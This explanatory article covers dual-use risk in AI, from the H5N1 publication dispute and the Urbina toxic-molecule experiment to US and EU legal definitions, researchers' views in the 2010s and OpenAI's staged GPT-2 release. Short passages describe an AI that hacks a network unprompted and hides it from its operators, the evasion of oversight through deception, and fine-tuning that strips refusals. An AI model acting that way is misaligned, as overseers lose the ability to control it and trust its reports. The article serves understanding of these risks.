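# Dual-use risk in AI research and how researchers' views of it have changed

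## What does "dual use" mean for an AI model?

A technology or research finding is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers models, the code that trains them and the papers that explain how they work. For example, a system that finds flaws in software helps engineers fix them, but it also helps intruders exploit them.

Many AI researchers gave dual-use risk little thought in the 2010s. They routinely published their methods, and often their finished models. Some of the best known have since said they were wrong, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Others looked at the same systems and kept their earlier view. The disagreement matters for deciding whether companies should let anyone download their models and whether researchers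 should publish everything they find. The answers depend partly on what "dual use" means, and the term came to AI from two other fields that use it differently.

### Two older meanings

In export control, dual use means that an item has both civilian and military uses. Wildlife film-makers and soldiers both use night-vision equipment, for example. Governments list such items, usually by technical performance, and a company may need a licence to sell a listed item abroad. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation works this way and covers software and technology as well as goods. Some forty states coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples of items the arrangement covers. Export controls work best for items that officials can stop at a border.

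Life scientists distinguish beneficial uses from harmful ones, whoever the user is. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, describes dual-use research as work that could serve "both beneficial and detrimental purposes". The worry is often less about equipment than about knowledge, such as a method, or a result that shows other people what is possible.

A dispute over bird flu made this meaning familiar. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread among ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had similar results. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that the US government had paid for both projects. The two teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.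 According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Health officials feared that it might start to, and the papers described changes that might help it do so.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on legitimate research that someone could misuse, to read both manuscripts before publication. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish neither in full and leave out the details a reader would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board judged that the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the risk that someone would turn the methods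 into a weapon. The board was also worried, though less so at first, that another laboratory might repeat the work and have an accident. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes the board's chair as stressing that people with a legitimate need for the details should still get them.

The board could advise the journals but had no legal power to stop them or change the text. In January 2012 flu researchers declared a 60-day pause in this line of experiments, which ended up lasting about a year. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that 40 researchers started the pause. The White House issued a policy on dual-use research on March 29, and at about the same time the board changed its advice after receiving revised manuscripts. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

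The altered viruses were already in the laboratories, and the board's main concern was that publication would give a competent stranger methods to follow. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that the board asked whether this knowledge, in the hands of someone malicious, could lead to a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918.

### Why a trained model fits neither meaning well

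A program trains a modern AI model by adjusting numbers called weights until the model does well on its training data. Large models have billions of weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. Shevlane observes that AI scientists build the objects they study, whereas most scientists find theirs in nature. An AI researcher changes something in the training process, measures how the resulting model performs and writes up the comparison. Colleagues who want to check the result need the code, and no description of the model is as exact as the model itself. By the ordinary standards of science, a careful researcher therefore uploads everything. Shevlane says AI systems travel with "diplomatic immunity", meaning that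 people at first receive them as scientific knowledge, although they are also machines that strangers can use.

A reader of Fouchier's bird flu methods would still have needed a laboratory, materials and training, whereas someone who downloads a model already has a working tool. The biosecurity board's proposed remedy, cutting details from the methods section, is also hard to apply to a model, because its several billion numbers contain no separate passage to delete. Developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests, but neither is as clean as a redaction.

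Some AI models are also hard to classify because they are so general. To put an item on an export list, officials must be able to describe what it does. They can specify a laser by its wavelength and power, but a language model has no comparable specification, because the same system translates contracts, tutors children and writes code, and users keep finding new things it can do after its release. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, compare AI with biology, where specialist bodies sort microorganisms into risk classes. They suggest that AI researchers could also assess risks before a project starts, but concede that this is hard when so much of the work aims at very general capabilities. Narrower models can be dual use too. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a June 2026 paper on models trained on biological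 data, points out that a model able to design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, can also change what a finished model does at a small fraction of the original training cost. A law firm can fine-tune a general model on its own documents. The same procedure can weaken or remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model, so testing the model as released only partly shows what people who have it can make it do.

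Finally, nobody can recall model weights once they are released, because they are a computer file that can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. A developer that keeps the weights can still cut off access. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on national security grounds. About three weeks later, the broadcaster DW reported that the restrictions had ended. Anthropic could carry out the order because its customers reached the models through a service that the company ran. It could not have cut off access if the weights had been on thousands of private computers.

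The same order also strained the export-control meaning of dual use. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), noted that the government had used rules about foreign military intelligence, which the regulations tie to particular countries such as China and Russia, to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, whatever the country or purpose. The firm thought the government had a factual basis for its concern, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but called the worldwide reach "without precedent". One customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the directive set aside. When the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls, his statement, which Fox Business quotes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also freed the company from licences for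 "deemed" exports, which are disclosures of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States.

### From closed to open

A developer has many options between keeping a model secret and releasing everything. Whittlestone and Ovadya break the choice into content (what the developer releases), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). A company might publish a paper now and the code in six months, or give the full model to a few universities and a weaker one to everybody. The table orders the main options by how much outsiders receive.

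| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | At most a paper about the model | Full control |
| Limited access | Chosen partners use the model through a service | Choice of users, monitoring, power to end access |
| Public service | Anyone who accepts the terms can use the model; the weights stay with the developer | Monitoring, blocking of accounts, new safeguards, power to shut the service |
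| Open weights | Anyone can download, run and fine-tune the model | None over copies already downloaded |
| Fully open | Weights, training code and training data | None over copies already downloaded |

Specialists call the limited and public services "structured access". The developer controls the service, and people use the model without ever holding its weights. Some services also let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it, so the developer can still inspect what they do. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and data. Companies and journalists often call such models "open source", although many come without the training data that another team would need to rebuild them. In a staged release, the developer publishes progressively larger versions of a model and watches for misuse in between, as OpenAI did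 with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

Moving from a public service to open weights matters most for misuse, because the developer loses the power to correct a mistake. Proposals to regulate weights start from that concern. There are also strong reasons for openness, and people who try to write principles for the field tend to want both openness and protection against misuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya found this conflict within the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI of 2018. One of its principles recommends restricting open access when misuse would endanger public health or safety and is very likely. Another is that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". They also noticed that practice in 2019 was less open than this ideal. Most researchers did not always publish systems that a stranger could run, often for practical or commercial reasons unrelated to safety.

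### A drug-discovery model turned around

The best-known demonstration of dual use in AI came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used AI to search for new medicines. The organisers of a biennial arms-control conference in Switzerland invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse such tools. "The thought had never previously struck us," its researchers and their co-authors wrote afterwards. Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, and King's College London described the work in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

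In this kind of software, a generative model repeatedly proposes candidate molecules, other models predict each candidate's properties, and a score based on those predictions steers the search towards better ones. When the software is used to design medicines, predicted toxicity lowers the score. For the experiment, the researchers changed only that term, so that predicted toxicity raised the score. In under six hours, the software generated about 40,000 candidates that it rated as highly toxic. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

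The team did not make or test any of these molecules, so the figure of 40,000 counts predictions, and some of the new structures may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. The presence of known agents on the list is some evidence that the search worked as the researchers intended, but it is little evidence about the other molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of October 2026, concludes, correctly on this evidence, that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a system built for therapy, but did not establish how toxic the particular products would be. A person with such a list would still have to make a substance, which takes skill, equipment and ingredients. But Urbina and colleagues pointed to the many companies that synthesise chemicals to order, and described the checks on that trade as few.

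Little separated the program's beneficial and harmful uses. The beneficial version already contained a model of toxicity, since a program cannot avoid poisons without some way of recognising them, so no one could have removed the harmful use and left the helpful one intact. Urbina and colleagues recommended precautions and did not conclude that such work should stop. Their recommendations included offering models to the public through a service, supplying code and data on request, setting up a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and teaching computing students about misuse early in their training. They also observed that nobody had trained them to consider misuse, and that machine-learning research did not require it.

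### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Dual use is a property of a technology, while misuse is something people do with it, which in discussions of AI means deliberately using a system to cause harm. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the Center for American Progress quotes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), distinguishes misuse from malfunctions, in which systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways", and from systemic risks of wide adoption, such as mass job loss. The report classifies loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, as a malfunction.

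A single ability, such as finding security holes, can lead to misuse, accidents or loss of control. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network is misusing it. If the hospital's own technicians use the model to test their defences and it crashes the patient records system, that is an accident. If the model breaks into another network without being told to and hides this from the technicians, they have lost control of it. Biologists make a related distinction between biosecurity, which concerns deliberate harm, and biosafety, which concerns accidents. The board that reviewed the H5N1 papers weighed the two separately.

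The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better engineering reduces accidents but doesn't discourage criminals, who may welcome a more reliable tool. Restricting access to a model keeps it from some criminals but does little about a system that deceives its developer. A researcher can also dismiss the idea of AI escaping human control and still worry a good deal about fraud or biological weapons.

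### What the law calls such models

US policy combined several of these ideas in one phrase. On October 30, 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which introduced the "dual-use foundation model". The definition, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has two halves. One describes a type of system: an AI model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters, which are in essence its weights, and applicable across a wide range of contexts. The other half concerns danger. The model must show, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives these examples:

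- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A further sentence provides that a model meets the definition even if its developer supplies it with safeguards against such uses.

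The drafters had clearly considered fine-tuning. The definition covered what a model could potentially do as well as its present behaviour, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests still counted. In other respects, the term "dual use" fit the definition loosely. The definition did not require a military use, and it included evasion of human control, which differs from misuse because it need not involve anyone who intends harm. The size and breadth requirements also excluded some systems. A specialised drug-discovery program like the one Urbina and colleagues repurposed would not have qualified, because it lacks the breadth required by the first half of the definition.

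The category lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

In European Union law, "dual use" remains a term of export control. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead uses the term "general-purpose AI models" and places stricter duties on those "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic), even if no one has shown that the model can do something dangerous. The European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. A code of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

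The current American term is "covered frontier model". It comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled, does not define the term. It directs agencies to develop a classified set of tests of cyber capability and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models cross the threshold. The tests do not cover biological weapons or the evasion of human control, both of which the 2023 definition mentioned. Developers may submit their models for assessment voluntarily, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order still treats advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools, much like the goods on the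 Wassenaar lists.

It is hard for an outsider to tell how many models the term covers. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House completed the voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not release it. On October 13, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered.

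## Why did many AI researchers give misuse little weight in the 2010s?

Bengio began doing research in 1986, and for most of his career he did not think about dual use. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he explains that he was looking for a few simple principles that might explain intelligence, much as a few laws explain a great deal of physics. His results seemed very far from human ability, and the work felt purely academic. He writes that "it never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous or whether some code should be kept from the public, which he now calls short-sighted.

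Bengio also lists arguments that he accepted at the time and describes as common in the field. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by their misuse or by loss of control. He expected society to enjoy large benefits well before any serious danger arrived. He also believed that nobody could yet design safeguards for human-level AI, since it would probably work quite differently from existing systems. He read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of machines more capable than people. He understood the argument but continued his work, expecting AI to turn out well with some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons.

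Most of these arguments concern machines as capable as people. They are a reason to think loss of control was remote, but a much weaker reason to dismiss misuse, because a system that does most things badly can still help someone do harm. For example, a program that only recognises faces can help a police state find dissidents. Bengio is also only one researcher, and he was describing his earlier views after changing his mind. The interviews in Shevlane's dissertation cover a wider range of people.

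### What opponents of restraint believed

Shevlane conducted the interviews between 2019 and 2021, when many researchers had strong opinions about OpenAI's decision to hold back the larger versions of GPT-2. He uses pseudonyms for the interviewees and describes the critics' arguments without counting how many people held each one, so the dissertation is better evidence of how researchers reasoned than of what the average researcher thought.

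Several critics believed that scientists produce knowledge and that knowledge is good for the world. Shevlane asked "Heydan", the most senior researcher at a large company laboratory, what to do with a model that seemed harmful on balance. Heydan could not think of such a case, and said that Albert Einstein and Richard Feynman, as pioneers of nuclear science, still thought it had done more good than harm. Shevlane doubts this, since Einstein came to regret signing a letter in favour of an American bomb. Behind Heydan's answer is a serious idea, held by many AI researchers, that people understand intelligence best by building it. On that view, a working model is itself a scientific result.

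Shevlane replies that people can build a thing without understanding it. Researchers readily admit that they do not know how their models work inside, and only about 10 of the 1,449 papers submitted to the 2019 meeting of ICLR, a leading conference, tried to find out. The models are still useful to whoever has them. "Jessie", a researcher at Google, suggested that pushing authoritarian governments into AI research might even be good, because education tends to undermine totalitarian rule. But better surveillance software does not threaten a government the way evidence of its crimes does. When Shevlane asked a few researchers how much AI research could be useful for surveillance, one said probably all of it and another said over half. Shevlane's argument is strongest when applied to the release of trained models. A paper that describes an idea is closer to what people ordinarily mean by knowledge,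 although the biosecurity board that read the bird flu manuscripts thought written methods could be dangerous too.

Other critics accepted that people might misuse AI but thought preventing it was a job for governments and society. "Frankie", a researcher in the United States, said that the remedy for misuse is to stop the use, which researchers have no power to do. "Sam", a doctoral student, said that researchers know the technology but not economics or regulation, so the best they can do is explain the risks to everyone else. "Noel", a professor who also worked for a technology company, said that someone can stab a person in the eye with a pen, and argued that social conditions determine whether a technology does good or harm. In 2019, researchers at the software company Salesforce argued that a model's developer should not be the main focus of efforts to govern it, because other people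 adapt the model after its release. They estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, while fine-tuning another language model, BERT, for a particular task cost about $3.

"Charlie", a doctoral student at a large North American laboratory, objected that society does not make decisions as a single person would, and that much of what happens is driven by economic incentives that nobody controls. "Robin", who worked at OpenAI, started from the same facts about cost as the Salesforce researchers and reached the opposite conclusion. Few groups can afford to train a large model, but almost anyone can afford to adapt one, so a developer has the most influence just before release and gives it up by publishing the weights. Robin's argument seems better. Laboratories cannot punish misuse as governments can, but even with a law against misuse, a developer can still be careful about what it releases.

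"Elliot", a doctoral student in Canada, expected to do harm but carried on, saying, "If I don't do it, someone else would." Jessie likewise thought that China would develop surveillance technology whatever Western researchers did. If a rival is about to publish the same result, a researcher who holds it back loses the credit and protects nobody. This excuse is weaker when the rival is further behind, because a year's delay can give defenders time to prepare, while a week's does little. It is also weaker for expensive models, which fewer groups can build. And it justifies too much if everyone relies on it, because laboratories that could have agreed to wait would each have an excuse to publish first.

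Finally, some researchers feared that public alarm would damage the field. AI had been through "winters", when funders lost patience with unkept promises and withdrew their money. One researcher compared exaggerated claims about AI to credit-card debt that the industry would have to repay. Another heard that lip-reading software could be used for surveillance and complained that people developing it for patients with impaired speech would struggle to raise funds. These worries are reasonable, since a scare can stop useful work, but Shevlane found that researchers applied them selectively. They were happy to tell the public that AI systems often fail, but they disliked anyone saying that rapid progress was a source of risk. "Tyler", a doctoral student at Cambridge, said researchers had one conversation about the future of AI among themselves and another in public. That habit also undercut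 Sam's position, because governments can hardly deal with misuse if the people who understand the technology avoid talking about it.

Fear for the field's reputation predated the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-2. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) reports on a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017, where participants worried that technical researchers were reluctant to discuss malicious use because the association might tarnish the field and lead to less funding or premature regulation.

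### How careers rewarded openness

Researchers also had practical reasons to publish everything. AI researchers make their reputations mainly at a few conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. According to Shevlane, job advertisements ask for papers at these conferences, and both companies and universities consider publications when deciding on promotions. Reviewers judged a paper on its scientific merit and looked favourably on a link to the code. When training a model was too expensive for others to repeat, they expected the authors to upload the model. Risks to society had no particular role in this system, and Shevlane knew of no attempt before 2019 to reduce them by changing how researchers shared their work.

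A doctoral student who withheld code gave up an advantage with reviewers to prevent a harm that might never have happened, and no reviewer would have given the student credit for it. Worried researchers could still choose other topics, but they had little incentive to discuss misuse in their papers.

Companies were also largely open about their research, even though they could have kept their discoveries to themselves. Google published 178 papers at NeurIPS in 2020, more than any university group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave commercial reasons for this openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that able young researchers want to show other people what they can do and so prefer employers who let them publish, which gives companies that want to hire them a reason to be open whether or not they care about scientific progress. Doing its own research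 also keeps a company's staff skilled enough to use other people's discoveries, and giving software away can increase demand for something else the company sells.

Published papers from the period show the effect of these habits. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied 100 of the most highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, noting which qualities it presented as desirable, whether it connected the work to a need in society and whether it discussed possible harms. Two people independently rated 40 of the papers and agreed substantially in their judgements about harms and social needs.

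Of the 100 papers, 98 did not refer to any negative potential, one mentioned it and one discussed it. This category included every kind of harm, so at most two papers can have mentioned misuse. The papers also gave little attention to social needs: 68 named none, 17 named one without explaining how the work was connected to it, and only four explained the connection rigorously. Researchers mostly promoted their work on technical grounds, with 96 papers stressing performance, 89 generalisation (working well on new data or tasks), 84 efficiency and 77 novelty. None mentioned justice or respect for persons.

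Researchers may think about harm without writing about it, especially in a short paper meant to please reviewers. Birhane and colleagues chose conference papers partly because limited space makes authors focus on what they expect the community to value. The counts are therefore good evidence of publication norms but weaker evidence of private opinions. Highly cited papers from two conferences also may not be representative of the field, and the older ones appeared before the rapid progress of the 2010s.

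The same study casts doubt on one of Bengio's reasons, that the research was "only academic". People at companies helped write 24% of the influential papers it examined from 2008 and 2009, and 55% of those from 2018 and 2019. Bengio himself says that AI had stopped being detached from society about ten years before he wrote his essay. He responded at the time by thinking more about the good it could do, in areas such as medicine and climate change.

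### OpenAI's case for giving AI to everyone

Some people favoured openness because they had thought about misuse. On December 11, 2015, a group of researchers and investors announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI acknowledged that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly. It named Bengio as one of its advisers.

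OpenAI's founders mainly feared that one company or a few people would control a powerful AI. The journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether openness would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Musk said they had debated the question quite a bit, and that the "best defense" against misuse was to let as many people as possible have AI (a remark Bostrom quotes). Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the few who are not, and that many AI systems would likewise hold back the occasional bad actor. If there were only one supremely powerful system and Dr. Evil got hold of it, he said, nobody could stop him.

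The argument works only if most people are good and defence is roughly as easy as attack. Bostrom gives the example of a future in which anyone can cheaply engineer a destructive microorganism but protection remains very expensive. If many independent groups could make one, somebody eventually would, by accident or on purpose, and the others' good intentions would not help. Altman's reasoning is more convincing for threats such as spam, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers and a single failure is not a disaster.

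Even the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the best-known criticism of open release at the time, treated misuse as a smaller problem than losing control of AI. His essay *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) imagined a careful developer, Dr. Good, who publishes the principles of advanced AI while still testing whether it is safe. A careless rival, Dr. Amoral, downloads the work and switches on a machine that nobody can control. Alexander thought wide access made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, but he feared that it might become far more capable than people within weeks. He almost welcomed the idea of Dr. Evil using such a machine, because then at least someone would be in control of it.

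One reply to the essay, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that open code might help Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral. But it argued that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions had, so governments could detect a secret project and stop it. This argument is sensible for the first such system but weaker for a model that someone else has already trained, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

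OpenAI's leaders heard these objections early. On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI could be "actually very dangerous". Musk passed the message on to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the laboratory got closer to building AI. He said "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk answered "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the correspondence from the court case *Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI later quoted the exchange in its own defence, in a statement on its website about its dispute with Musk.

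Sutskever's remark about recruitment supports Bostrom's account of why laboratories publish. The emails also show that OpenAI's leaders saw openness as temporary less than a month after announcing it, although the founding statement had set no time limit. They had considered that sharing might become dangerous, but they discussed this in private, and Sutskever did not say how to tell when to stop.

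### Bostrom and the malicious-use report

Bostrom was already well known for *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the risk that advanced AI could pose to humanity, but his 2017 paper on openness was relaxed about the near future. He listed ways people might misuse AI: terrorists could gain new weapons, hackers could launch cyberattacks, and oppressive governments could use facial recognition to target dissidents. He still expected a little more openness to do more good than harm in the short and medium term. He argued that much of the research was already public, so slightly more openness would have little effect. Basic research was not tied to any one use, and AI promised large benefits, such as reducing road deaths, which he put at 1.2 million a year worldwide. Each dangerous use also had a possible beneficial one; surveillance, for example, might reduce crime.

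Bostrom did not try to measure any of these dangers against its counterpart, and "perhaps at least equally plausible" is a weak reason to set a risk aside. But he made a serious argument. He worried about AI more than most people did, and he had considered misuse before deciding, for the time being, in favour of publishing.

Bostrom's concerns were about the longer term. Laboratories will be close together in the race to build a machine more capable than people if everyone has the same algorithms. If the leader needs six more months to make its system safe, a less careful competitor may overtake it in that time, so the leader has a strong incentive to skip the work. The same applies if safety measures make a system run a hundred times more slowly. Openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, but Bostrom thought it would probably make the technology harder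 to control. He favoured openness about safety methods and a laboratory's goals, which would not make the race closer in the same way.

The most direct warning about misuse came a year later, in the report on the Oxford workshop. Its 26 authors included OpenAI staff, academics at Oxford and Cambridge, and a member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, so their warning did not depend on forecasts of superhuman machines. They called AI dual use "in the same sense that human intelligence is" and doubted that researchers could avoid work with harmful applications.

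Brundage and colleagues based their predictions on a few general properties of AI. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and its owner can make more copies of it. It can also put distance between attackers and their victims. Other people often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would make familiar attacks more common, make some new attacks possible and change what a typical attack looked like. Their main example was spear phishing, in which a criminal studies a particular person and writes a message to deceive them. Spear phishing works better than ordinary phishing but takes skilled labour. Software that did the research and writing would allow criminals to deceive many people individually.

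The report divided the threats into three areas:

- **Digital security:** automated hacking, personalised fraud and the imitation of people's voices.
- **Physical security:** attacks with drones or other robots, including commercial ones that terrorists repurpose.
- **Political security:** mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should alert the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of dual use, such as computer security. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

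*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made only tentative proposals about openness. It raised the question of whether some research, for example on hacking, should go through a risk assessment before publication. It suggested sharing sensitive results only with organisations that met certain security and ethical standards, and letting customers use a system through a central provider without seeing its technical details, an early version of structured access. It said that restricting code would probably not work completely, because some people would not comply and capable attackers could steal it, but that it could hinder less capable ones. It also insisted that nobody should cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was to keep an advantage over competitors.

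Organised protest in these years centred on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, argued in 2015 that such weapons might start an arms race, make wars more likely or help terrorists and assassins. Bengio supported a ban. The campaign asked governments to ban a product and left researchers free to publish as before, which fitted the common view that society was responsible for controlling how AI was used. Bostrom remarked that he had not heard anyone call for publishing the code of autonomous weapons, so researchers did not have to choose between their principles about openness and their fears about war.

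### Was the low concern justified?

AI researchers in the 2010s did discuss the risks of their work. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reported from that year's NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) that many researchers were starting to think about the long-term implications of AI, and that the programme included a symposium on ethics. Ben Goertzel, who worked on open-source AI, wrote on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben (2016), that readers were alarmed when an article he co-wrote in favour of openness raised the idea of giving the general public designs for advanced AI. According to Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016), by August 2016 there had been a year of discussion about how open AI research should be, and people concerned with AI safety disagreed among themselves.

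Misuse was a small part of discussions about the risks of AI. Brundage and colleagues noted that AI safety research dealt with unintended harm, and that writing about AI and society had paid more attention to problems such as biased algorithms than to deliberate attacks. Because even the people most worried about AI focused mostly on other problems, it is less surprising that their colleagues gave misuse little thought.

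The best defence of those colleagues is that the models were weak. OpenAI's founders described the AI of 2015 as impressive but narrow, and it is hard to name a serious harm that secrecy would have prevented for most of the code researchers published in those years. But narrow systems were enough for some kinds of misuse. In late 2017 people began using face-swapping algorithms to put other people's faces into pornographic videos, which became known as deepfakes. Reddit and other websites tried to suppress the videos and discussion of the technique. Brundage and colleagues thought this had probably slowed the spread somewhat, at least among less skilled users. People could misuse these algorithms even though they were nowhere near human intelligence, so Bengio's reason for not worrying did not apply to them.

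The weakness of existing models also justified low concern only until stronger ones were built. Researchers could reasonably publish a harmless model in 2016, but they had no agreed way to tell whether a later one was harmful. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* accepted that assessing risk before publication might be premature, and asked what conditions would make it appropriate. Researchers expected their systems to improve, so they had good reason to answer that question early.

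How much individual researchers thought about misuse at the time is harder to establish. Someone who regrets a choice may remember being more careless than they were, while someone who still defends it may remember having thought it through. Bengio warns that his own thinking is probably biased, as most people's is. The Montréal Declaration of 2018 also fits awkwardly with his memory. He says it came out of his discussions with colleagues in the humanities and social sciences, and it included the principle on restricting open access. OpenAI's founders, whom he advised, had publicly answered a question about Dr. Evil three years earlier. The idea that some code should not be public was therefore available to him, even if he never applied it to his own.

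## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2 and GPT-3?

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to release most of it. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and by predicting one word after another it could continue any passage a user typed. Given two sentences about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a news story featuring a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. GPT-2 used mostly familiar methods and often needed several attempts to produce something coherent, but OpenAI's staff thought it wrote far better than earlier software.

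OpenAI had trained four versions of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper, the smallest version and some code for generating text, but held back the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason. Staff feared people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

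Shevlane interviewed "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI, about how the laboratory reached this decision. During 2018, staff experimented with the model and asked others whether to worry about it. Some told them not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, Cameron used GPT-2 to write false stories about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Colleagues who saw such samples became more alarmed. In January 2019, Google researchers listed writing long, realistic articles among the "exciting potential applications" of a similar design. Cameron expected Google to release its work in the normal way and wanted OpenAI to frame the discussion first.

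The decision was partly symbolic. Cameron thought the field should start changing its publication norms while this still looked like a joke, so that it would be ready in five years, when the norms would matter a great deal. On the day of the announcement, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark of OpenAI's policy team explained their thinking in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. Brundage said that laboratories had withheld results before, but OpenAI was openly giving misuse as its reason and hoped to start a debate. Clark compared this to a lawnmower company that opens its publicity by saying the mower leaks a little oil.

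### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI first described its plan as a "staged release" in May 2019, when it published the second-smallest version. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's final report on the experiment, list the four releases. (Early accounts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its news stories, out of 10 |
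|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

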